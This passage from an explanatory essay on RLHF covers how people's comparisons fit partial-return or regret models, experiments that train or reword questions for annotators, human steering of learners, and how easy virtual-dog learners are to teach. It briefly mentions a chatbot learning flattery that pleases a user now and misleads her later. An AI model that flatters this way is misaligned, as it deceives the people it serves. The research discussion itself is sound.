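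The choice of model mattered more for learning. With fewer than about 100 answers, a learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return, but with 181 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons only to help the partial-return learner, which without them did worse than a van moving at random. But the regret model assumes that people recognise the best move when they see it, and beginners often won't.

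Many systems still use partial return because it is simpler to compute. If people actually answer by regret, such a system learns a measure of how good each decision is and wrongly uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

### Showing, training and rewording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to whichever model the learner uses. All participants first learned the rewards of the delivery game, so the researchers could check each answer against both models, but the learner received only the answers.

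The table compares each group with people who got no such help. "Fit" is the share of answers that match the intended model's, assuming the model always picks the better clip. The last column shows whether the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving more or less often, as the researchers judged from graphs.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (helped / not helped) | Fit (helped / not helped) | Learned reward function |
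|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 75.3% / 48.6% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 75.8% / 55.9% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 75.5% / 53.7% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 75.4% / 68.8% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 65.2% / 54.8% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 68.7% / 69.9% | Better |

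In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. They weren't told to use the number, but their answers became much more consistent with it. This method can't work in practice, because displaying the number requires already having the reward function.

Training doesn't require that knowledge when people answer. Participants practised calculating the quantity, saw a worked example and got feedback on 12 practice comparisons. They were also taught what to ignore, which for partial return included a path's future prospects. The effect on fit was significant for both models (p < 0.01). But during the main task, the researchers also replaced the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with one that named the quantity, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from that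 of the question.

Better agreement with a model does not guarantee a better reward function. Training people on partial return improved the fit a great deal but led to a worse reward function, probably because of the weakness described above. A partial-return learner needs pairs in which one clip ends early at the destination to set the overall level of the rewards. The clips came from random moves, and few pairs included such a clip. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learner did much better. It had also done well with answers from people trained on regret, even though those answers were wrong for its model.

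A follow-up with ten people per group tested whether the training carried over to a new game about a spaceship. The partial return training did carry over, with a fit of 86.3% compared with 60.0% without training. The regret training made almost no difference to the fit (72.6% with training, 72.9% without), perhaps because the calculation tired people, who reported more trouble focusing. The learned reward functions improved in both cases.

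The easiest intervention is to reword the question. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not detectably move answers towards regret, which untrained people already followed fairly well. In a version of the game with random teleports, rewording did not significantly change how well answers fit the intended model.

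These groups were small, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate data point, even when the same person gave several, so a few people could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. A company that kept all its annotators might see much weaker effects.

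### Whether a clearer question stops people steering

None of these experiments varied what people believed the learner would do with their answers. In the extended formula, the interventions change the quantity that replaces r and do not change κ·V. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do cite the ultimatum-game work by Treiman and colleagues as a reason to treat feedback like survey answers, which depend on how the researcher asks. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) also analyse RLHF as survey design, and find that companies disclose too little about it for outsiders to evaluate the results.

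A narrower question might still help. A person asked "which path has the highest score so far?" can steer the machine only by giving an answer she knows is false. A thumbs-down on a good joke isn't false in the same way, because nobody specified what the button means. The chatbot could ask the woman with the tax question how much she enjoyed the answer and, separately, whether she wants more jokes. She could then answer both honestly. This would fail if she suspected that her first answer would also bring more jokes, and none of the studies here tested it.

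Telling people how the learner will use their answers is similarly appealing, because the designer would no longer have to guess whether an Instagram user thinks the app counts seconds or likes. But people change their behavior in response to this information, as the music listeners did when they heard which signals mattered.

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020) gives direct evidence that understanding a learner helps people steer it. An algorithm searched for the highest point of a curve that only the participant could see. It chose one point at a time, and the participant reported the curve's height there. Among the 21 participants, those who understood how the algorithm searched deliberately reported wrong heights, and it found the peak significantly faster.

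This steering helped because the participant wanted to find the peak and the algorithm was searching for it. But anyone who later used the reported heights to draw the curve would get it wrong. Similarly, a chatbot might serve the woman well by following her clicks and still have a false record of what she finds funny. When people who want different things share a model, an explanation also helps each of them pull the model further toward their own preference. Explaining is safest when the rule for combining answers gives nobody a reason to misreport, as with the median on the humour scale.

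### Following a rule they disagree with

Training people to fit a model could change what they want, or hide it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they aim to change only how a person turns her reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. They add that even a perfect description of how people naturally answer might be hard to learn from, so a designer could still have good reason to ask for a different kind of answer.

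They also reply to a narrower objection, that the training may simply have taught people the game's rewards better. If so, trained people's answers should have fitted both models better, but people trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the regret model worse than untrained people's did.

This reply is convincing but incomplete, because the experiments couldn't detect a change in what people want. The researchers assigned the rewards, so participants had no wishes of their own about where the van went. A test would have to ask people neutrally, before and after the training, about something they already care about.

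Participants' own ratings are better evidence that training can hide what people think. After the training, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Many people in the partial-return group were evidently marking clips like the drive towards the coin as better when they thought them worse.

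In the delivery game this does little harm, because a learner that knows the map and has the right rewards can work out that the coin isn't worth the detour. A chatbot has no such map, so if its annotators may judge only the immediate outcome of an answer, they can't mark down flattery that pleases a user now and misleads her later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. People who judge outcomes can teach a learner that winning a lottery is better than losing, and people who judge decisions can teach it that buying the ticket was unwise.

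Their training also differs from what OpenAI did with InstructGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the designers graded candidates partly on how they wrote responses to sensitive prompts. This selects people by their judgment, whereas teaching them a rule about adding up rewards only affects how they report that judgment.

### Learners that people can predict

The designer can also build a learner that suits the way people already teach. Milli and Dragan speculate that simpler robots may be easier to teach, but they did not test this.

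*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that comes close. In it, 791 people trained virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started next to its door, so the trainer had to drive it away from home and then teach it to turn round. The dogs learned in different ways, but an ideal teacher could train any of them in 11 steps on average. As before, γ is the weight a learner gives to a reward one step later.

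| How the dog learned from ratings | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Latest rating counts for 90%, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Latest rating counts for 90%, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Latest rating counts for 90%, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Latest rating counts for 90%, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Adds up all ratings for an action | 30–33% |
| Averages all ratings for an action | 26–27% |

People did best with dogs that gave little weight to later rewards. But they struggled with the simple dogs that added or averaged ratings, even though those dogs ignored later rewards completely. The reason is probably that those dogs are slower to change their behavior. Suppose a trainer rates a step to the left +1 three times and then −1 once. The dog with γ = 0 now values the step at −0.8, while the adding dog values it at 2 and the averaging dog at 0.5. Only the dog with γ = 0 has changed direction, as the task requires.

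Some trainers could preview how each possible rating would change the dog's preferences. This did not raise the success rate (p = 0.42), though successful trainers needed slightly fewer steps. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) suggests that such displays help mainly when the learner is already easy to understand. In that study, untrained users chose examples to teach two algorithms. They had more success with the one that copies the most similar example than with the one that builds a tree of if-then rules. Extra information about progress improved their results only with the first algorithm.

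In Yuan and colleagues' study, by contrast, the students who taught maps did better with the more complex, teacher-aware learner, perhaps because they could see its beliefs.

In the dog and map tasks, the researchers had told people what to teach. A learner that is easy to teach is also easy to steer, so the most teachable dog would be a poor design to copy for the joke-telling chatbot. If one thumbs-up determined 90% of the chatbot's estimate of what the woman liked, it really could lead to a run of jokes, and she would be right to withhold it.
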